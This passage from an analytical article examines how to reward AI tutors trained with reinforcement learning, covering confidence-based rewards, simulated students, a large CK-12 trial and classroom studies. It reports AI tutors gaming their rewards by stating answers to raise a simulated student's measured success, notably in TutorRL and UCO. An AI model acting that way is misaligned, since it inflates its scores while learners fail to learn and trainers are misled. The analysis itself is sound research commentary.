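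Testing whether a lesson helps later learning is harder still, because the trainer needs two copies of the student, one with the lesson and one without, and has to teach both the next topic in the same way. Each reward then requires more computing and arrives later, and differences between the two training runs add noise.

### Does confidence show progress?

Instead of waiting for a test at the end, a trainer could check after every message whether the student has become more likely to give a right reply. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, have Gemini 2.5 Pro write five correct replies that the student could give next. They then calculate the probability p that the student model assigns to the likeliest of them. Half of their "progress reward" depends on

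$$\tanh(2 \ln p)$$

The other half measures how similar the student's actual reply is to the correct ones.

Despite its name, this reward measures the student's current confidence and similarity, without subtracting an earlier value. The confidence part also barely changes until the student is almost certain. It is −0.21 when p is 0.9, −0.88 when p is 0.5, and within 0.001 of its minimum, −1, when p is 0.1. Whole sentences usually have probabilities much lower than 0.1, even when the student understands, because the student could word the same idea in many ways.

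The student's confidence is also measured with the tutor's latest message in view, so the tutor can raise it by stating the answer, as in TutorRL. Wei and colleagues warn that giving confidence too much weight encourages this behavior. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of solutions given away from 12.9% to 14.9%. But lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the share even more, to 16.8%, so confidence doesn't fully explain why tutors give solutions away.

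In the main test, the student's success rate rose by 30.2 points with the full method and by 28.6 without the progress reward. It rose by only 23.5 points without a second reward, which was given for offering slightly less help than the student would find easiest. All these figures come from retesting the student on the same problem with the conversation visible, so they may include copied answers.

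### Is a language model a fair stand-in for a student?

EDUARDO's student makes real mistakes, which is an advantage over many simulated students. The researchers don't ask it to act confused, so the tutor has to work on problems the model actually fails. However, the model's original training probably covered most school maths, so a good conversation may help it recall a method it already has, whereas a child may need to learn the method for the first time.

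Models that play students are poor at imitating particular people. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models the beginning of real conversations between tutors and middle-school students, and compared the models' next messages with the students' own. GPT-4.1, with a prompt adapted from TutorRL's, made the same kind of move as the student, such as giving an answer, 50% of the time. When the student made a mistake, the model made the same mistake only 2% of the time. Training on real conversations helped, but a small Llama model trained this way still matched only 8% of the mistakes. No simulator could match every message, since a student might have replied differently on another day. Still, a tutor that learns to correct a model's mistakes may get little practice with the ones children make.

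*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulated student's validity depends on specifying what it knows and how it learns. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutors, lists behaviours to compare between simulated and real learners, including their mistakes and when they ask for help.

A better simulator may also produce a better tutor. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated chess student and used it to reward a tutor. Human experts rated this tutor above one without reinforcement learning and above one that had GPT-5.4 as its simulated student. The reward also included scores for factual accuracy and teaching style, so the simulator may not fully explain the higher ratings. The study didn't measure whether players improved.

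### One million real students

Using real students avoids the problem of simulation, but their knowledge still can't be observed directly. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) worked with online science courses run by the CK-12 Foundation, a nonprofit. When a student got a question wrong, the system showed a randomly chosen form of help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, and asked the student to try again. Its designers wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement. Schmucker and colleagues call both "unobservable", so they used measures such as success on the second try and an ability estimate based on first answers throughout the session.

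These measures can favour different kinds of help. On one biology question about cell membranes, students succeeded on the second try 77% of the time after reading a paragraph and 69% after a hint. The hint led to a higher average ability estimate (0.20 against 0.09), but this difference could be due to chance. Across biology questions, success on the second try had an average correlation of only 0.04 with success on the next question. A low correlation is unsurprising because single answers are noisy, but it makes immediate success a poor guide to learning.

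For 178 biology questions, choosing the help for immediate success led to 67.2% success on the second try and an average ability estimate of 0.25, while choosing it for ability led to 60.6% and 0.33. The researchers settled on a reward that weighted immediate success at 0.4 and ability at 0.6.

Later results were noisier, which made them much harder to optimise. The choice of help made a significant difference to the second try for 83% of biology questions, but to ability for only 13%. When the data couldn't show which help was best for the combined reward, the algorithm chose the help with the best second-try results.

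A live trial with 166,000 practice sessions compared the resulting choices with random ones. In biology, success on the second try rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. A reward based on real students' results can therefore improve teaching, at least within a practice session. The trial didn't test what the students remembered later.

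### Trials with human learners

The research on TutorRL, EDUARDO and UCO doesn't measure what people learn from these tutors. Trials of other AI tools show that people can perform better without learning more. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students did better in practice with an AI assistant but worse once it was taken away. It also cites a programming study in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both raised task scores, but neither increased what students learned. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI that gave answers harmed learning. Almost all the harm disappeared when the AI withheld answers and offered hints designed by teachers.

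Developers can also program a tutor to withdraw support gradually, which EDUARDO's tutor never learned to do. Hou, Lee and colleagues programmed a tutor to give more help each time a learner didn't use the help offered, and to return to the lightest help as soon as the learner did. In a trial with 131 adults, this tutor gave the full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for a tutor designed only to ask questions. The trial compared mental effort, delegation and frustration, so it doesn't show whether people later did better alone.

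A UK classroom trial came closer to testing later learning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students who asked for help were randomly assigned either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM and 60.7% of the time after help from a human tutor alone. The test was only one question, and the human supervision may have contributed to the result.

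LearnLM had looked much worse with a simulated student. In the TutorRL evaluation, LearnLM 2.0 Flash raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points, while the tutor that usually gave away the answer raised it by 36.2. A trainer who chose between them by simulated gains would have picked the second. However, the classroom trial may have used a different version of LearnLM, and it didn't include the TutorRL tutor.

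Exams without the tutor provide a fairer comparison, but they need many students. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pilot with 52 students, half of whom were meant to get practice problems chosen by reinforcement learning and half problems in random order. All took a midterm and a final exam in person. If exam scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 26 would have a standard error of about four points, so the pilot could reliably detect only a large benefit. Because the students switched groups after the midterm so that everyone could try both kinds of practice, the final exam can't show which kind produced more lasting learning.
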